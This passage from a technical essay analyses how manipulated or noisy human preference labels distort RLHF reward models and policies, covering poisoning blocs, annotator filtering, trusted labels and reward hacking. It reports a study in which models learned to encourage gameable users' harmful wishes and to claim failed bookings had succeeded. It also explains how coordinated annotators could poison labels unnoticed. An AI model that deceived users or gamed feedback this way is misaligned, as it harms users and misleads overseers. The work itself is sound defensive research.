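At ε = 0.1, κ(ε) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, which is 0.081. It measures how much one label can help determine which split is real. If 1% of contexts are biased, the bound is 0.11γ after 1,000 labels and less than 0.0001γ after 10,000.

The bound therefore falls quickly as labels accumulate, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary. Gaikwad claims there that any algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" to find the right answer, and gives the number as exp(nαε²). But n is the number of samples, so this expression cannot be the number required. Under the theorem, ruling out a loss above 1% of γ takes at least ln(25)/(ακ) labels, or about 4,000. That number grows in proportion to 1/α and roughly in proportion to 1/ε², not exponentially.

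A larger problem is that the two worlds the proof compares differ in both which answer is better and the direction of the bias, as the table shows for ε = 0.1.

| In the biased contexts | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A | B |
| Chance that a label picks the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a label picks A | 60% | 60% |

The proof multiplies the divergence between 60% and 40% in the middle row by nα, the expected number of labels from biased contexts, and concludes that the developer can gradually tell the worlds apart. But the developer sees only the answer recorded in each label, as in the bottom row. That row is the same in both worlds, so the divergence is zero for any n, as it was for the honest and manipulated worlds.

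Gaikwad's formula is still a valid lower bound on the loss, but it badly understates it. With zero divergence, the same proof gives γ/4 for any number of labels. The exact figure is γ/2 if a wrong choice causes the same loss in both worlds. A developer who trusts the labels loses nothing in World 1 and γ in World 2. She gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin, which loses γ/2 on average in either world. Gaikwad's title claims that "the gap always wins", and in this construction the result is stronger than the theorem suggests, because extra labels do not reduce the gap at all.

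### An oracle that flags biased contexts

Gaikwad also proposes a "calibration oracle" that identifies the contexts with biased feedback. The developer collects labels only in those contexts and takes a majority vote. According to the second theorem, this reduces the loss to a chosen level η after the developer examines about ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) contexts. With the same numbers as before, the developer would examine 23,000 prompts and label the 230 that were flagged.

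The developer needs to use the vote to count how often the labels pick the better answer, which is 60% of the time in World 1 and 40% in World 2. She cannot do this without already knowing which answer is better. She can only count votes for A, and she gets about 138 out of 230 in both worlds, so even though she can use the oracle to find where the bias is, she cannot determine its direction.

Both theorems would hold if labels picked the better answer 60% of the time in each world. A would then get 60% of the votes in World 1 and 40% in World 2, so a majority vote would identify the better answer. But this describes honest annotators who find the comparison difficult. More labels would also close the gap without the oracle, and the oracle would only reduce the need to label prompts from other contexts.

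Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a detector in place of a perfect oracle. One is to train two preference models on different parts of the data and flag prompts where they disagree. This would miss a consistent lie, since both models would learn it. Another is to look for large errors on a separate audit set, which can work if the audit labels are trustworthy. To measure the size of the bias, Gaikwad recommends "held out adjudicated comparisons", meaning ones that somebody has checked. These would also supply the direction that the oracle lacks.

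None of this has been tested experimentally. An early draft mentioned small illustrative experiments, but the third version, which Gaikwad posted on 15 September 2025, describes experimental protocols and reports no results. No later version had appeared by December 2025.

### What agreement can reveal

The developer can't distinguish the honest world from the manipulated one by A's share of the vote or by how often annotators agree. In both worlds, two randomly chosen annotators agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

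Agreement rates are also hard to interpret by themselves. InstructGPT's rate of about 73% could arise if annotators split 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if they all agreed on 45% of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest. The two cases call for different remedies, because more labels would measure the majority preference more precisely in the first case but would reveal no preference where annotators chose at random.

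*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement into problems with the task, ambiguity in the text and differences in perspective. The first group includes careless work, unclear guidelines and missing context. Annotators may therefore disagree often because the developer wrote poor instructions. They may also agree often because they use the same shortcut.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

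A more refined approach uses the pattern of agreement to estimate each annotator's reliability. Most such methods build on Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true verdict: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each label under each true verdict. The matrix can represent general accuracy as well as particular habits, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult.

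The true verdicts and the tables are both unknown at the start, so the method estimates them in turn. It uses provisional tables to calculate the probability of each verdict on each comparison. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate how often each annotator was right, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Suppose Ana is estimated to be right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl 60% of the time. If Ana picks A and the other two pick B, the odds in favor of A are 9 × (⅔)² = 4 to 1, provided that A and B were equally likely at the start. The method therefore gives A an 80% probability of being the true verdict, even though the majority picked B.

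This works well when annotators make mistakes independently. But a second set of estimates always fits the labels equally well, with every true verdict reversed and an annotator who was right 90% of the time now right 10% of the time. The calculation usually starts from majority votes, which in effect assumes that most annotators are better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for most topics, but it is in doubt when someone may have captured a topic.

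Annotators who coordinate can do more damage. Suppose five people label a specialised topic. Three always choose the answer that mentions a certain brand, which has nothing to do with quality, and two honest annotators choose the better answer 84% of the time. The model fits the labels best by treating the brand rule as the truth. It then estimates that the three are perfectly reliable and that the two honest annotators are no better than chance. Even if only two of the five follow the brand rule, the labels are more probable if that rule is treated as the truth than if quality is. Starting the calculation from majority votes may avoid this error, but only because the calculation then stops at an answer that fits the data less well.

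Huang and colleagues also reduce the weight of contested comparisons in training. When annotators are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote at a middling setting of their formula. This keeps the model from learning too much from a narrow majority, but it also reduces the weight of comparisons where honest annotators vote against a bloc, while those labelled only by the bloc get full weight. They report better results than standard training on alignment benchmarks. They acknowledge that some annotators may be adversarial, but a test on noisy labels does not show how well the method would work against an organised group.

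### What filtering does to minority views

The simplest way to use reliability scores is to remove the annotators who score lowest. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A nine times in ten, and the other 20% sincerely choose B nine times in ten. A member of the majority agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 69% of the time, and a member of the minority only 31% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would remove the whole minority before any random clickers. Removing the minority would raise A's share from 74% to 90%, and its fitted lead from 1.05 to 2.20.

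The filter is better at telling minority annotators from random clickers when contested questions are rare. If the minority dissents on only a quarter of comparisons and everyone has the same tastes on the rest, its members agree with others 69% of the time overall, well above the random clicker's rate. The harm a filter does to minority views therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the annotators.

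Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on real data. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two had kept both the individual labels and a record of which annotators were spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and separate quality checks identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

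The team ranked the annotators by three common measures of quality and removed those at the bottom. On the harmful-language data, two of the measures did better than removing nobody, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. That is at most five people, so even a perfect filter at this setting would have left 14 of the 19 spammers in place. On the crowdworker survey, no measure ever classified people more accurately than simply treating everyone as honest. Beyond about 5%, removing more people moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average.

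The filters failed partly because their designers expected spammers to be erratic. Most of the actual spammers varied their answers about as much as everyone else. Those who stood out varied less than honest people, often repeating the same answer. These spammers were low-effort annotators rating text or answering a survey, so the figures may not carry over to comparisons between chatbot answers.

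Majority voting can discard a minority's views even when no annotator is removed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted models to the safety judgements of different demographic groups and compared them with a model of the majority vote. Most groups had consistent rules under which some content the majority had called safe was unsafe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn these rules. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) blames the usual quality statistics, because a project can raise its agreement score by dropping annotators who disagree.

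An alternative is to keep everyone's labels and predict each person's judgement separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 English datasets of text ratings. The predictions were worse for annotators who tended to disagree with others. They were not significantly better for annotators who had supplied more labels, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to represent them well.

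### Labels without a preference behind them

Distinguishing lies from honest disagreement assumes that honest annotators have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers.

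In a dataset called PRISM, some people scored very similar exchanges more than once, and in 20% of these cases their scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, scores differed by that much in 36% of similar pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases selected because the annotator had scored identical exchanges differently. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases, and in 14 had made one up on the spot from whatever seemed important at that moment. Because of how the cases were selected, these figures do not mean that 57% of all labels reflect no real preference. The data also consist of scores rather than choices between two answers, and someone whose scores drift may still choose consistently when seeing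 both answers together.

In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Their labels therefore lower the average harm rating, whereas random empty labels would average out to a tie as more were collected. Consistency checks could identify some of these annotators, but they would miss a liar who always favors one company, just as they miss an annotator who always chooses the longer answer.

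Researchers who favor pluralist approaches, which try to represent different views instead of averaging them, can partly answer this by pointing out that variation can be informative. A person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn that the preference is weak. *The Consensus Trap* recommends keeping the full distribution of labels for this reason. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the point about weak preferences but object that pluralist methods still assume that each label reflects a preference. For example, someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 has not revealed two perspectives that a model should represent.

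Pluralism would limit manipulation but not prevent it. In the manipulated world, a model that kept different views apart would treat the third of annotators who lie as a community with its own tastes. This would limit the bloc to a third of the influence, whereas pooled labels would let it decide the result for everyone. But the bloc would get that third whether or not its members were sincere.

### What trusted labels add and what they cost

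Trusted labels come from people the developer has reason to believe are honest, independently of the annotators she is checking. Trusted annotators would choose A 60% of the time in the honest world and 40% of the time in the manipulated one, a difference she cannot detect from ordinary labels. Trusted labels also fix Gaikwad's remedy. If the 230 flagged comparisons go to trusted annotators who pick the better answer 60% of the time, the majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, as the theorem requires.

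The oracle is then valuable too, because without it the developer would have to collect about 23,000 trusted labels at random to get 230 in the biased 1% of contexts. At a hypothetical $20 per trusted label, flagging would reduce the bill from $460,000 to $4,600. By the same formula, specialists who are right 90% of the time would need to label only 15 flagged comparisons, so at that price for ordinary trusted labels, they would be worth hiring at up to about $300 a label. Each topic on which the bias might point a different way needs its own set of labels. Trusted labels can also be used in hidden test items while annotators work, but these too can reveal a bias only on the topics they cover.

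A random audit can easily miss a narrow attack. Suppose an attacker has mislabeled every comparison in a slice that makes up 0.5% of the data, and the developer has experts relabel 1,000 comparisons chosen at random. About five will come from the attacked slice. If the experts also disagree with 27% of the honest labels, those five will be hard to pick out from some 270 ordinary disagreements.

Once the developer has trusted and ordinary labels for the same topics, she can compare them to estimate the bias of the ordinary ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* similarly compares labels from people with labels from an AI judge. If the trusted and ordinary labels match on cooking but differ by 20 points on financial advice, she can keep the ordinary labels for cooking and rely on the trusted ones for finance. Her precision on finance then depends on how many trusted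 labels she has for it. With 400, she will know A's share to within about five points, and a million more ordinary labels would not improve that estimate.

Checking whether preferences are stable also costs more, because annotators have to repeat work. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that full checks would be expensive but expect a small set of repeated items to be useful. They leave open how much checking is needed to make a difference and whether filtering by consistency improves the reward model.

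The developer also has to decide whose labels to trust, and that choice depends on the true objective. If the goal is to meet her own written standard, her researchers can supply trusted labels. If the goal is the average welfare of users, no expert can report other people's preferences, so she needs a representative sample of users who have no reason to lie. A sample of friends, employees or specialists would be biased.

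Trusted labels attract manipulation because they carry so much weight. If 92 of 230 trusted labels favor A, someone who switches 24 of the others to A gives it the majority, regardless of what thousands of other annotators reported. The developer therefore has to guard her trusted annotators far more closely than the rest, for example by drawing them at random and keeping their identities secret.

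## How optimisation changes the gap

A reward model can do well on a test set and still produce a bad policy. The test measures its average performance on answers that the starting model tends to give, whereas training shifts the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest. If manipulated labels cause the reward model to overrate one rare kind of answer, its average performance hardly changes, but training can make that kind of answer common.

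### A rare answer with a high score

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about savings. Before training, 20% of its answers are good, with a true value of 1, and 79% are ordinary, with a true value of 0. The other 1% recommend a fraudulent investment and have a true value of −2, but manipulated labels have given them a proxy score of 2. The reward model scores good and ordinary answers correctly. As before, the KL-penalised policy weights each answer's starting probability by exp(λr̂), where r̂ is the proxy score and λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty.

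| λ | Good | Ordinary | Fraudulent | Proxy value | True value | True value with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 26% | 2% | 72% | 1.70 | −1.17 | 0.93 |

Training helps at first because it also makes good answers more common. The true value peaks at 0.28 near λ = 1.1 and falls below the starting model's at about λ = 1.9. The proxy value rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress. The score excess, which is four times the share of fraudulent answers, grows from 0.04 to 2.87.

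She would not have found the problem by testing accuracy on the starting model's answers. The reward model picks the better answer in 94% of pairs drawn from the starting model, ignoring ties in true value, but in 2% of pairs drawn from the policy at λ = 4.

Low average error on the training data cannot guarantee a small true-value loss. If fraudulent answers started at one in a million, the reward model would be almost perfectly accurate, but a policy trained without a penalty would still end up giving only fraudulent answers. With a penalty, fraudulent answers outnumber good ones once λ exceeds ln(0.2/p), where p is their starting frequency. This threshold is 3.0 when p is 1% and 12.2 when p is one in a million, so making fraudulent answers 10,000 times rarer only about quadruples it.

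### Which behaviors training amplifies

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for how the KL-penalised optimum changes the frequency of any behavior:

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(λr̂)) / E[exp(λr̂)],

where g is 1 for answers that show the behavior and 0 for the rest, and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. When λ is small, the behavior becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. As λ grows, the highest scores count for more and more, and the direction can reverse.

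Suppose half of a chatbot's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. The reward model gives every correction a score of 0. It gives 95% of the agreeing answers a score of −1, but the other 5% use a kind of flattery that a bloc of annotators always rewards, and these score 3. As optimisation strengthens, agreement falls from 50% to 44% at λ = 0.5, then rises to 58% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 2. A developer who tested the policy after light training would conclude that the reward model discourages agreement.

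Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the learned reward into αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a feature that the preference data reward for no good reason, and α measures how well the reward is aligned. His Goodhart proposition shows that the trained policy weights answers by exp(αq/β) and by the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among equally acceptable answers. As β, the strength of the penalty, falls, the second factor can outweigh the first.

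The proposition does not show how soon this happens. In one of Gans's examples, two common answers have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third, which starts with a probability of 2%, has an acceptability of 0.4 but earns the highest reward. Average acceptability starts at 0.743 and tends to 0.4 as the penalty vanishes. Because the third answer's reward is only 0.02 above the best answer's, the average first climbs to about 0.86 and falls below its starting level only when β is under about 0.008. In the savings example, where the fraudulent answers lead by a full point in reward, the policy is already worse than the starting model at β = 0.5. How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how rare an answer is and how strongly the bad labels favour it.

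### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known curves showing how optimisation changes the gap between proxy and true objectives come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Even without any dishonest annotators, the proxy reward model's score kept rising as they optimised against it, while the score from their gold model, which stood in for the true objective, rose and then fell.

In a more recent experiment, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly reversed between 0 and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 10% of the labels reversed, the model's ranking changed on 11% of the test comparisons, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points because some of the new rankings were right and some were wrong. The average margin between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about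 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Wu tested this on 200 prompts with n up to 64, using a reward model trained on the original labels as the gold standard. The gain in gold score shrank as the corruption rate rose, reaching zero at 50%. Every proxy, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its chosen answers higher scores as n increased.

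These random reversals removed the benefit of optimisation but did not push the policy towards anything harmful. As corruption increased, the reward model made fewer confident correct predictions, but the number of confident errors did not rise. The model did rely more on answer length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Manipulated labels can do more harm than random reversals because they create confident errors. In the savings example, best-of-n selection raises the true value to 0.62 at n = 8, but lowers it to 0.17 at n = 32 and −0.42 at n = 64.

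Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to reverse. Reversing the comparisons with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Honest annotators are also least likely to object to a colleague's label on a close comparison, so an attack on these labels would be hard to notice. However, the experiment measured overall damage, whereas an attacker who wants to promote one kind of answer would choose labels by topic.

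Average accuracy can hide a larger drop on one topic. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1 8B with several kinds of label noise. With a kind it calls "shift", at a 50% rate, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 82.9%, but reasoning accuracy fell from 80.4% to 76.4%. When half the labels were arbitrary, the average fell to 75.7%. *CleanRM* (2026) explains how noise that varies from answer to answer can produce confident mistakes. Where the flip rate is high, the false labels dominate the training gradient, and the reward model memorises them.

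### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward model do not make the policy worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy step by step towards answers that score above its current average. In the paper's simplest case, where answers share no features, the push towards an answer equals its current probability multiplied by the amount its score exceeds the average. Training therefore has little effect on a rare answer at first, however high its score.

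In the savings example, good answers start with a push of 0.20 × (1 − 0.22), or 0.156, while fraudulent ones start with 0.01 × (2 − 0.22), or 0.018. Without a KL penalty, the true value rises above 0.9 while fraudulent answers stay below 2%. Fraudulent answers eventually take over, but only after well over ten times as much training. The table of KL-penalised policies shows where training settles for a given penalty, and a developer who stops early may never reach that policy.

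Shang and colleagues prove that errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives have a negligible effect for a limited time. The guarantee covers only short training, because the longer training runs, the rarer these answers must be at the start, and this limit shrinks exponentially. They also find that a wrong score is harmless if it is below the starting policy's average score. For example, if annotators rate a terrible answer as merely poor, training still avoids it. The exception is the best answer, because a score that low keeps the policy from learning it.

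Some labelling errors even help. Suppose the best answer, worth 1, starts at a probability of 1%, a mediocre one worth 0.8 starts at 50%, and the rest are worth 0. With correct scores, the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.195 and the best one 0.006, so the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the labels wrongly score the mediocre answer at 0, only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that training with such an error can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

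Manipulated labels are more likely than accidental errors to be harmful, because an annotator who wants to promote an answer has to raise its score above the average. Promotion also works best on answers the model already produces fairly often. A low-effort annotator who always chooses the longer answer unintentionally promotes common answers too, since long answers are common. Random clicking shrinks all the score margins, which acts mostly like a stronger KL penalty. A strategic annotator who demotes a rival to their preferred answer might accidentally help if the rival is mediocre and common, but they have just as much reason to demote the best answer.

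Backdoors are an intermediate case. Harmful answers were rare in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, which helped protect the policy, but such protection is temporary, and a second pass over the data weakened it.

The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features. In a neural network, an update that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, so a rare answer can become more likely because it resembles a common one. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight each error by the harm it is expected to do. On real language models, these measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. The measures also require trusted test labels.

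### A few users who reward bad behavior

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. They simulated the users with language models and started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. The true objective was to serve users without harming them, and a separate language model judged most of the behavior.

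In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a harmful wish, such as using drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. In another, users asked it to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, but they could not see the failure. The researchers trained the model on the users' feedback after each round of conversations. At first the model almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the harmful wishes and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

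The researchers then made most users in the first setting sensible and a small minority "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even without descriptions that called the gameable users gullible.

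The 2% figure understates the contamination, because gameable users supply all of the feedback on their own conversations. A model that can tell them apart from honest users can please both groups, so feedback from the honest majority does not correct its behaviour towards the gameable ones. If good treatment is worth 1 and harmful treatment −2, treating 2% of users harmfully lowers the average true value only from 1 to 0.94. On two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than before training.

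Most of the gameable simulated users would be honestly reporting what they liked at the moment, although Williams and colleagues note that some real users might reward harmful replies on purpose. An adversarial user could exploit the same mechanism, but would affect only the replies given to people the model cannot distinguish from that user.

These results also make rare errors less reassuring to a developer. Harmful replies were rare at the start of training, but the model still learned to produce them. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training method was good at detecting how subtle changes to harmless replies increased the reward. A series of small changes can therefore lead to a reply that the starting model would almost never give.

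The study's main weakness is that no real person gave feedback. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems, and they wrote the prompts that made users gameable. Paid annotators are also harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average, unless the annotators write the prompts themselves and reveal something about who they are.

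The team's remedies worked only in part. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's benchmark results. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

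### How much protection the KL penalty gives

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking on the premise that a proxy is most reliable for behaviour like the starting policy's. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the starting policy's. In the savings example, the correlation r is 0.60, so the reward model counts as a proxy, and the policies at λ = 2 and λ = 4 are reward hacking.

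Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the new policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer has become, minus 1. At λ = 1 in the savings example, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08, and the actual gain is 0.10. At λ = 2 it guarantees no gain, and the true value has in fact fallen by 0.04.

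The theorem suggests penalising the square root of χ² instead of the KL divergence, because the KL divergence stays small even when a rare answer becomes common. If one kind of answer rises to half of the total, the KL divergence is 1.6 if it started at 1% and 6.2 if it started at one in a million. The corresponding χ² values are 24 and about 250,000. In the savings example, the χ² penalty at the strength given by the theorem produces about 90% good answers and 10% fraudulent ones, with a true value of 0.69. The best KL penalty produces a true value of 0.28.

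Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 |
| Trained with no penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented a collapse, which is strong evidence that a developer should use one. The difference between the two was small, and results varied more between runs with the KL penalty. The figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess which strength is best. Nobody had manipulated the labels, so the test does not show how well either penalty works when the proxy's errors favor a particular answer.

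For systems that act over many steps, a penalty on each action can fail altogether. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels, and a policy trained with a KL penalty on its actions did no better than the starting policy. A policy trained with a penalty on the situations and actions it reached did much better. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

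The developer needs to know r to set the χ² penalty using the theorem, and concentrated corruption makes r easy to overestimate. Suppose she asks trusted experts to rate 100 answers from the savings chatbot. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is fraudulent. In that case the proxy and the experts agree perfectly, r appears to be 1, and the theorem gives a penalty of zero.

Even at a well-chosen strength, the KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, because it depends on how far the policy has moved and not on whether the labels were honest. In the savings example, the developer gets at most 0.28 from the manipulated labels, while honest labels at the same setting would give her 0.44 and also allow a weaker penalty. A strong penalty therefore limits the loss of true value from bad labels but increases the loss when labels are good.

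### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping can work better than the KL penalty when policy-gradient training reaches the good answers first, as in the savings example. But the developer has to know when to stop, and the proxy score doesn't show this. Williams and colleagues kept the version with the highest reward because they reasoned that a developer would do so in practice. That version was harmful.

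She needs trusted ratings of the current policy's answers to detect when the true value starts to fall. In the savings example, the true value falls from 0.28 to 0.14 between λ = 1 and λ = 2. With about 350 trusted ratings of each policy, that drop would be twice its standard error. To run the same check on the 2% of users in the simulated feedback study, she would need a far larger random sample, or one that deliberately includes vulnerable users. Checking the reward model is only a partial substitute. Wu found statistical tests that detected even 10% corruption, but they require several trained reward models or a reference known to be clean.

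Labelling the policy's new answers can correct the proxy if honest annotators supply most of the labels. At λ = 1, about one in ten pairs of savings answers contains a fraudulent one, up from one in 50 at the start, so new labels reveal the problem faster. Suppose the people promoting the fraud are 10% of all annotators and succeeded because they supplied nearly all the earlier labels on that topic. The developer now assigns pairs to annotators at random, and honest annotators choose a good answer over a fraudulent one 95% of the time. The fraudulent answer then wins fewer than 15% of these comparisons, and its score drops below the good answer's.

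Collecting fresh feedback fails as a correction when the people who reward bad behavior always judge their own conversations. Williams and colleagues collected fresh feedback in every round, and the harm still grew because the gameable users kept approving of what the model had learned to tell them. A developer who trains on user feedback would need other people to judge a sample of those conversations, including enough from small groups of users whom the model might treat differently.
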